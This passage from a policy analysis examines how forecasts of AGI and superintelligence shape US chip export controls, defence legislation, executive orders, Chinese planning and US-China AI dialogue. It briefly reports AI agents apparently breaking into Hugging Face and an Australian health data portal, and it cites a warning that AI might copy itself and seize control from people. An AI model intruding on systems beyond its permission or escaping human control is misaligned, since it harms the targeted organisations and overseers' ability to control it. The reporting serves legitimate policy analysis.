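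Anthropic and OpenAI made their firmest commitments on bringing in evaluators, the one step that a company can take alone. Slowing down is harder, because a company that does it alone may fall behind. Bringing in evaluators is still a more convincing signal than praising an essay, since they might find something embarrassing. Their findings could also improve everyone's estimate of the risk of losing control.

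But evaluators at two American companies can't tell Beijing what the US government would do with a superintelligence. A Chinese official might also remember Amodei's 2024 essay, which called for "robust military superiority". Amodei may have changed his mind, or he may think the United States can slow down and stay ahead. Either way, the official has to guess which of the two essays American leaders would follow once they could achieve that superiority.

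## How have the forecasts shaped United States policy?

What Washington has funded, ordered and banned since 2022 gives foreign officials some evidence of what American leaders expect from AI, but most of these decisions have more than one possible cause. A government may block chip sales to China because it expects AGI within three years, or because it wants to hold back a military rival regardless of how AI develops. It may allow the sales because it expects slow progress or simply wants the money.

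Four kinds of evidence help to tell these causes apart. A document's instructions may refer to AGI or only to AI in general. A decision may come soon after forecasters change their dates, or soon after a scandal or a trade deal. The decision's design may make sense only if the forecast is right, for example if its deadlines fall just before the forecast date. The people who made the decision may have explained what they believed. All of this evidence can mislead, because officials sometimes leave out a forecast for fear of ridicule or include one to win an argument about money.

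The table sorts the main documents by their words and design.

| Document | What its orders or proposals cover | Would it make sense if AGI never came? |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum (October 2024) | The most capable AI models of the day | Yes |
| The U.S.-China Commission's recommendation (November 2024) | Racing to AGI | No |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | AI companies, data centres, chips and exports | Yes |
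| Section 1535 of the 2026 defence act (December 2025) | Planning for AI that could reach AGI | Only as a precaution |
| Pentagon AI strategy (January 2026) | Getting existing AI into use quickly | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Cyber defence, and models that are good at hacking | Yes |
| Executive Order 14434 (September 2026) | The government's name for AI | Yes |

### The Manhattan Project that Congress did not fund

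The Commission asked Congress for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposed long contracts for private AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for their supplies. DX is the highest priority rating in American defence procurement, and suppliers must fill DX orders before all others. The programme would therefore have supported existing companies rather than set up a secret government laboratory.

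The forecast clearly shaped this advice, since few people would propose a crash programme to acquire a technology they didn't expect until 2060. Rivalry with China shaped it too. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) explains that Congress created the Commission in 2000 to monitor the security effects of trade with China. Its members were therefore always likely to see AI as a contest. But rivalry alone would have justified more research money or tighter chip controls, not a programme aimed at AGI.

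Two years later, Congress has not set up the programme. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The Commission had made the same comparison, but for a different goal. The closest thing in scale is the $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure that the administration requested in the 2027 defence budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or somewhat over $30 billion in today's money. However, armed forces would have uses for that much computing power with or without AGI, and the same request includes $53.6 billion to expand drone production. House appropriators called the plan to fund all this outside the normal budget process "risky and uncoordinated".

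Congress showed little interest, probably in part because private companies were already racing with their own money. The Commission's 2026 report makes claims that do not depend on a forecast. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, the Commission found that China's military is seeking Nvidia's best chips and that the United States leads in computing power mainly because of export controls.

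### Strategies that would suit almost any forecast

Joe Biden signed the National Security Memorandum a month before the Commission reported. The memorandum mainly covers "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance. It therefore applies to newer models as the cutting edge advances, whether or not anyone would call them AGI. It told agencies to adopt frontier models faster, test them for dangers and help protect AI companies from spies. Introducing the memorandum, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said experts' predictions ranged from a revolution within a few years to a plateau, and argued that the government had to be ready for any of these outcomes.

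Some of his colleagues had a more definite view. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable systems, close to what people mean by AGI, quite likely during Trump's term. Such a forecast probably explains some of the memorandum's urgency. The forecast would be hard to infer from the memorandum's orders, which would have been sensible even if such systems were expected much later.

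Trump's AI Action Plan opens with a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Although that phrase sounds like Bostrom, the plan's reasoning is closer to Ding's. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan therefore aims to get American chips, models and software into use around the world, while keeping the best chips away from adversaries. David Sacks, who ran AI policy at the White House and helped write the plan, seems to have understood dominance as something like market share. He openly rejected the forecast of a rapid intelligence explosion. About two weeks after the plan came out, he wrote in a post that the leading models were clustering at similar levels instead of one of them leaving the rest behind.

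The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy emphasizes speed more than the other documents do. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, quotes the strategy's instruction to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and describes its "Barrier Removal Board", which is meant to remove anything that slows AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote its line "speed wins".

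In the strategy, Hegseth accepted the risk of "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. In AI research, alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, so he may have decided to tolerate some loss of control. He may also have meant only that work can start before offices and rules line up. In either case, the goal is to put existing models onto military networks, which is the problem Horowitz studies, and someone could support that goal without believing that AGI is possible.

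Two documents from June 2026 respond to what AI could already do. One of them, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to strengthen their computer networks and design classified tests of how well new models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order explicitly rules out any compulsory licence.

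The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this leaves gaps if big developers decline to take part. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government could test that model, so it didn't need to rely on a forecast. The second document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, is again about adoption and gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so they can adopt the most advanced models quickly.

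### A committee to think about AGI

Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 is different, because its operative words do mention AGI. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must:

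- write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence";
- analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI;
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and develop ways to defend against its use;
- work out how commanders could keep oversight of advanced AI and override it.

The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee, and most of the armed services send their second-in-command. The Pentagon must give Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

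Congress asked the Pentagon to examine a forecast without adopting it, and left AGI undefined. According to Kraus, an earlier draft defined it as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". When the final text appeared, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, which requires human-level ability at any task. A committee could reasonably conclude that AGI is already here under the draft's wording, or decades away under IBM's. The report will therefore be of little use unless it defines AGI.

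The committee's limited resources suggest that Congress did not consider the matter urgent. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They worry that its busy members will pass the work to subordinates. By the end of June 2026, nothing public showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee, though the law doesn't require it to announce this. Senator Jim Banks had written to Hegseth in March asking for a briefing.

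The deadlines in the neighbouring Section 1533 also suggest that Congress did not plan around the forecast. The section requires the Pentagon to develop a method for assessing the major AI systems it uses by June 2027 and to complete the assessments by January 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist before the assessments were finished. The section also exempts systems with fewer than 500 users a year, although the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people. Congress took the forecast seriously enough to ask for a report but not to fund one. That would be a reasonable response from legislators who think AGI is possible soon but unlikely.

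### Artificial intelligence becomes "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence. The order directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents (text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). It defines the new term as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence (quoted in Business Today, *'AI is like fake news'*). That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, such as a program that recommends films.

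Trump's order that agencies call AI "super intelligence" therefore contains no forecast of superintelligence in the usual sense. Hindustan Times links the order to public hostility to AI, citing a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter AI guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump compared the word "artificial" to "fake" in "fake news". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a statutory definition. If Congress adopted a new definition, it could change which systems existing laws cover.

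The renaming makes American documents harder to interpret. An analyst who counts references to superintelligence will find a surge starting in October 2026, mostly because of a style rule. A foreign intelligence service that didn't know about the rule might think Washington expected superintelligence soon, and that belief makes a preventive attack more tempting.

On the same day, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* reports that they agreed to internal controls, external audits and regular discussions of safety standards. The accord came two months after the attack on Hugging Face and less than three weeks after Amodei's call to slow down, so fear of losing control may have played a part. But a government that really expected an AI capable of overpowering its army would be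 unwise to leave the safeguards to the goodwill of competing companies.

Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its purpose is to coordinate the federal effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super ...". STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". His remark is close to the race narrative, the claim that states are already competing to reach AGI first and that the winner gains lasting power. But Clayton did not say what the United States must be first to build, or by when.

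The task force's work is more practical than its name suggests. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it will examine risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water, as well as biosecurity. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. It has 120 days to report. If that period began with the announcement, its findings are due on 1 February 2027, the day after the steering committee's. Emil Michael, one of its vice-chairs, also sits on the steering committee because of his Pentagon post, so the two reports may well agree.

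The Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its job as coordinating investigations and prosecutions over the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters, all of which is possible with today's models.

A bill in Congress deals more directly with an intelligence explosion. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who criticised the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a durable strategy, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports this, citing Politico. The bill is unfinished, but Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January.

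### From the first chip controls to the H200

Export controls on AI chips are the most expensive of these decisions, and successive administrations have changed them repeatedly. The controls began on 7 October 2022, nearly two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Date | Decision | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence required to sell China the best AI chips, with refusal as the norm | Chinese weapons, military planning and surveillance |
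| October 2023 | Tighter limits cover chips that Nvidia had adapted for China | Companies were getting round the first rule |
| January 2025 | Limits on chip sales to most countries, and controls on the weights of the largest closed models | Keeping the most advanced AI in trusted hands |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the weaker H20 chip | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers |
| May 2025 | Trump administration drops the January rule | Burdens on companies and damage to diplomacy |
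| July–August 2025 | H20 sales may resume, with 15% of the revenue for the government | Keeping Chinese developers on American technology |
| December 2025 | Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% for the government | Jobs, manufacturing and money for taxpayers |
| November 2026 | New rule on renting restricted chips abroad | Chinese developers were using overseas data centres |

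The first rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia reduced the data-exchange speed and sold China the A800 and H800, which could calculate about as fast as the banned chips. In 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test and relied mainly on processing performance, measured by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The main limit was 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 but had fast memory that made it well suited to running trained models.

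The H200 has a processing performance score of about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20 and over three times the 2023 export limit. Allowing its sale to China would have meant exporting a chip that Washington had treated as far too dangerous two years earlier.

In September 2022, shortly before the first controls, Jake Sullivan argued that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The H200 policy went back to the older approach, because the chip is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Trump did not want China to have.

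### How the expected date changes the answer

People who expect AGI soon have a strong reason to deny China chips. In a January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese developers, predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips. He argued that the United States and its allies might take a commanding and lasting lead if China could not get them. Even older chips would help China, because it could make up for their weaker performance by using more of them.

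Someone who expects AGI around 2050 would see the H200 chip as almost irrelevant to who builds it first, since its owners will have scrapped it long before then. The state of China's own chip industry by that time would matter more. If American companies stop selling to China, Chinese companies such as Huawei gain those customers and the money to improve. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the H20 sales in July 2025 by saying that Chinese developers should "get addicted to the American technology stack".

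An invented example shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose China makes one unit of AI chips this year. Without imports, its output grows by 50% a year. With imports, it can also buy two units a year, but its chipmakers lose customers, and their output grows by only 35% a year.

| Years from now | New chips that year if the US denies sales | New chips that year if the US allows them |
|---|---|---|
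| 1 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 25.6 | 13.0 |

If the United States refuses to sell chips to China, China gets fewer new chips for about four years than it would with sales, and more after that. Its total stock catches up with what it would have had with sales a little after year six. With these numbers, a planner should refuse to sell if they expect the decisive period in two years, and sell if they expect it in ten.

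The case for selling chips to China depends entirely on imports slowing the growth of China's own output. If that output would grow by 50% a year with or without imports, denial leaves China with fewer chips at every date, and selling has no security benefit even for a planner who expects AGI in 2050. Imports may have little effect, because Beijing was subsidising its chipmakers long before 2022 and wants to be independent of American suppliers anyway. According to UA.News, the U.S.-China Commission's latest report finds that Chinese companies still lag in processors, memory, manufacturing equipment and software. So four years of controls have not produced a Chinese rival to Nvidia, though nobody can know how those companies would have done with more American competition.

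Not everyone who thinks AI's effects depend on diffusion wants to sell American chips to China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) worries about the spread of Chinese open-weight models through the American economy, which it attributes to their low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance. It compares them to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked, and that Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. Its remedies include an American alternative that customers would choose. On this view, a chip sold to Alibaba might help train the model that wins those customers. The importance of diffusion supports selling chips only if the sales do more to tie Chinese developers to American technology than to help them compete with it.

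### What drove the chip decisions?

The Commerce Department's official reasons for its 2022 controls on advanced chips concerned weapons, military planning and human rights abuses, none of which requires AGI. But in a 2025 Wired article based partly on interviews with former officials, the China scholar Graham Webster reported that key figures in the Biden administration thought AI was nearing a point that could give a country major military and economic advantages. Some thought self-improving AI or AGI might be close. The forecast therefore probably contributed to the controls, and it may explain why officials gave up the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead. However, they had enough other reasons that some controls on advanced chips would have been likely without it.

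The January 2025 rule is the best example of a forecast shaping the design of an export control. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Few models, if any, had reached that level, but officials expected that some soon would.

Commercial interests explain the later reversals better than forecasts do. The administration allowed H20 sales again during trade talks in which it wanted Chinese rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many weapons. Lau and colleagues report that the H200 approval followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had cultivated a close relationship with Trump. Sacks's scepticism about rapid progress is consistent with the sales, and forecasters were moving their predicted dates later during 2025. But no forecast about AI explains why the government should take 25% of the revenue, since a fee does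 not reduce any danger the chips pose in Chinese hands.

In the spring of 2026, forecasters again moved up their dates for AI exceeding human intelligence, but the United States did not tighten its chip export policy in response. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records. Lau and colleagues report that 150,000 of these were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now counts as Chinese military companies. The two chipmakers had not yet shipped any of the chips, and Nvidia later stopped H200 sales to China.

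In November 2026, the Commerce Department began to close the loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. It also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that agents had investigated for suspected smuggling. The AI Futures Project made the largest change to its forecasts the same month, after METR's study of Anthropic. But Lau and colleagues link the new pressure on the administration to a scandal in which Huang admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump intervened. Timing alone can't show whether the forecast change or the scandal mattered more, but the public arguments in Congress were about spies and smuggling.

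### The 2027 defence act

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the president. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence act, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. At the start of December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills on chips to the final text. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes what they would do:

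- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and aims to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sold abroad, or to monitor stocks of them.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of the machines that make chips, after a period of negotiation with allies.

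Neither house has yet passed the final defence act, but Congress has passed one every year for over half a century. A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips.

The 18-month minimum would fit an early forecast quite well. If Trump signed the act at the end of December, the ban would last until at least mid-2028, past the AI Futures Project's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher. An 18-month ban would matter little to someone who expects AGI in 2050. But Lau and colleagues describe a recent draft that would have made the ban permanent, which would fit almost any forecast and also appeal to people who only want China to have worse chips.

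Senator Banks is a possible link between the forecasts and the chip controls. He championed the GAIN AI Act, backs the AI Overwatch Act, and wrote to Hegseth about the steering committee on AGI. But Basumallik and colleagues report that his letter suggested the committee focus on competition with China, so he might have backed the same chip bills even if he had never heard of AGI.

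## Do China and other states share the forecast?

The American case for racing to superintelligence assumes that China is doing the same. At a congressional hearing covered in AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator think tank, argued that the side with the strongest models and infrastructure would probably lead for the whole century, and not only in AI.

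Few people doubt that China wants to lead the world in AI, but a government can want the largest AI industry, the most automated factories and the best military drones without expecting AI to become smarter than any human. The evidence on whether China's leaders expect this comes from official plans, company heads' announcements, and where the money and chips go.

### AI Plus and the five-year plan

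In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI Plus initiative to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The initiative calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for an "intelligent society" by 2035. It sets no target for AGI. Much of it fits Jeffrey Ding's view that countries gain most from spreading a technology widely.

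In its guidelines for China's 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party told officials to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. It reserved "extraordinary measures" for a list of technologies that includes chips, machine tools and basic software, but not AI models. A government that expected superintelligence by 2030 would probably have put AI models on that list.

At least some Chinese officials, however, take the forecast seriously as a danger. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", though the Chinese phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose models such as chatbots. A September 2024 safety framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee is less ambiguous. It warns that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control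 from people. That concern doesn't show that anyone in Beijing wants to be the first to build superintelligence.

Official plans are weak evidence of whether a state expects AGI, because most American plans would also make sense if AGI never came. Judged by its plans, Washington isn't racing to superintelligence either. Rendall and colleagues similarly take the sale of H200 chips to China to suggest that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

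### Eddie Wu and Liang Wenfeng

Chinese company leaders are much more direct. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was now certain and would be only the beginning. He said the final goal was artificial superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI, and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

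These statements show that some people who run large AI projects in China believe the forecast. American executives say similar things and also have a commercial motive, since Alibaba rents out the computing power that Wu's future would require. But Wu described a future in which many AI agents and robots work with people. He did not present superintelligence as a way for China to dominate other states, and that idea is the part of the race narrative that matters most to a defence ministry.

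Whether we can infer anything about the state from Wu's beliefs depends on how closely he and the state work together. Under its policy of "military-civil fusion", Beijing can draw civilian companies into its military plans more easily than Washington can. If Alibaba built a superintelligence, the Party could presumably take it over without having planned to, or even having believed Wu beforehand.

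### Money and chips

In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. In the same month Amazon said it expected to invest about $100 billion in 2025 alone. Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, though these figures leave out much of what the Chinese state spends. The state's own funds put more money into chips than into models. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan, while the latest national chip fund has 344 billion.

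Chinese companies might believe the forecast despite their low spending. If Liang is right that chips are the constraint, they might be racing as fast as American export controls allow. At the same hearing, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute put China's lag at about seven months, which is short enough for a follower to keep trying to catch up.

Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is harder to fit into that explanation. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. A government that expected the contest to be over by 2028 would have wanted every usable chip. Refusing them makes sense for a government that thinks it has time to build a strong chip industry of its own by the 2030s. The order might also have been a bargaining tactic in trade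 talks, or a response to fears of hidden American tracking devices.

### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who thinks the narrative of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Chinese companies' practice of publishing their model weights fits this view, because a state that hoped to monopolise superintelligence would have little reason to allow it.

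Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that their judgement is about public behaviour. A secret project would look much the same from outside, and a country that is behind has good reason to keep quiet about its aims. There are also some signs that China is tightening control. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Most of the sources that Rendall and colleagues cite on China's intentions appeared between spring 2025 and April 2026, before AI systems became as good at hacking as they are now.

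American intelligence agencies describe China as a rival in AI but do not attribute the forecast to it. In the annual threat assessment of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the most capable competitor in AI and wrote that China aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. The 2025 assessment had already mentioned this goal, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The goal predates today's forecasts. China adopted it in July 2017, five years before ChatGPT, along with a target of a domestic AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion. China could meet both targets without coming near AGI.

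The assessment's section on AI mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The agencies were writing mainly about the coming year, which could explain the omission. But their next section discusses a quantum computer powerful enough to break today's encryption, so they were willing to discuss a machine that no country has built when they thought it mattered. Michael Kuiken, who wants the United States to assume that China could surprise it, would say the omission proves little, and the agencies could have missed a secret programme or kept their evidence classified.

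Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, came closer to expressing a fear of losing control. Presenting the agencies' assessment as director of national intelligence, she told senators that people must stay in control of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people". In the assessment's section on space, the agencies also predict a security dilemma, in which tougher American satellites will probably push rivals towards new weapons. In the AI section, they don't discuss whether an American drive to lead in AI could have the same effect on China. That possibility most worries Rendall and colleagues, who think China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold.

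The evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI and that some of its companies want superintelligence, but that its leaders have not organised the state around getting it first. Beijing's q in the earlier condition for a preventive attack is probably low for now, but it could rise quickly. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* treats Anthropic's Mythos as a sign that the stakes are growing, because the system found software flaws that the best human experts had missed. Chinese officials who dismiss talk of superintelligence may still respond to an American system that can find flaws in their own networks.

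### The battlefield singularity

Chinese military writers have an idea that sounds much like the forecast. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, found that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, the point at which human thought can no longer keep up with the speed of decisions and combat. Past that point, a commander who insisted on approving every action would lose to one who let machines decide.

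Vinge used "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The PLA's version requires much less, because a machine that can only aim a gun can still be too fast for people to keep up with. Kania notes that by "AI" she means narrow systems, not general ones.

Navies have faced a small version of the problem for decades. If a missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres a second appears over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship, it arrives in about 83 seconds. An officer who needs 20 seconds to assess each missile and order a shot can deal with four. Against 20 missiles arriving together, the ship survives only if a computer makes most of the decisions. The US Navy has had guns that can fire automatically since 1980. The battlefield singularity extends this problem from defending one ship to commanding a whole battle.

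The two ideas also lead to different dangers. The forecast of superintelligence makes states fear that one of them will gain a permanent lead. A battlefield singularity could happen to two evenly matched armies at the same time, without either winning an AI race. Each would feel pressure to take people out of decisions because the other might, and a false alarm could then turn into a battle before anyone could stop it. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not cover the conventional fighting that might lead to nuclear war.

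Kania thought the PLA might be less reluctant than the US military to take people out of the loop, though she expected it to worry about keeping control. She saw the PLA's interest in AI as partly defensive, since it feared falling a technological generation behind the United States. It also hoped to leap ahead by changing how wars are fought, for example by overwhelming an aircraft carrier's defences with swarms of drones. But she warned that the PLA did not appear to have a formal AI strategy at the time, and that its officers probably disagreed with each other.

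Since then, "intelligentized" warfare has become the PLA's standard term. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that Chinese doctrine divides modernisation into three overlapping phases: mechanisation, the use of information technology, and "intelligentization", or the use of AI and other advanced technologies for defence. In 2017 Xi urged the PLA to speed up intelligentization. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) surveyed 52 Chinese articles from October 2017 to December 2020 and found writers imagining a battlefield dominated by AI and autonomous weapons.

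The singularity is much less prominent in official writing. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", and Xi's report to the 2022 Party congress called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces, but neither document mentions a singularity. In early 2025 the PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, argued that AI should assist commanders without replacing them. Chinese defence experts have also published complaints about technical obstacles to military AI. The battlefield singularity therefore seems to have remained speculation by individual writers, while the PLA works on adopting AI.

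### One dialogue with two names

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the discussions candid and constructive. A few days later, when Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of the technology. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement, says the governments also agreed on a separate channel for de-escalating serious AI incidents. The White House did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose.

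*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry doesn't seem to have adopted the term. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" the following Monday. He also said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. China had used almost the same name for its first official AI talks with the United States, in Geneva in May 2024, and keeping it lets China treat the new talks as a continuation of something it had already accepted. We can't infer from the term "super intelligence" whether Beijing expects AI to reach that level.

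The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported a speech by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He said the United States had begun the work "by establishing a new dialogue with China on SI". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. But he didn't say that the promised exchange had happened, and neither government appears to have announced one since.

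An AI incident channel between the US and China could be useful even if both governments dismiss the idea of superintelligence. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks an obvious reason to use it would be an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. Without a warning, the victim might mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

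The channel works only if the government responsible knows what has happened. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to work out that its own agents were probably to blame. If the target had been a Chinese company, the US government would have had nothing to report during that week. Triolo argues that both countries would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country warns the other.

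A hotline call may also go unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

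### Britain, Canada and South Korea

AI may harm states that did not build it. VOA reports that Australia has accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. Most allies and middle powers have no realistic chance of building the leading models, so they depend on decisions made in Washington and Beijing and at a few American companies.

The British government has come closest to endorsing part of the forecast. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what people call superintelligence. The following month he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of possible "catastrophic" harm. Britain also founded the AI Safety Institute, which tests leading models, often before their release.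 In February 2025 the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

The institute gives Britain a better view of frontier AI than almost any other government has, but it relies on companies agreeing to be tested. Britain's access to American technology is also uncertain. The United States signed a Tech Prosperity Deal with Britain in September 2025, then suspended it three months later over unrelated trade disputes. Britain has another reason to worry about the dominance forecast, because its nuclear deterrent usually depends on a single submarine at sea.

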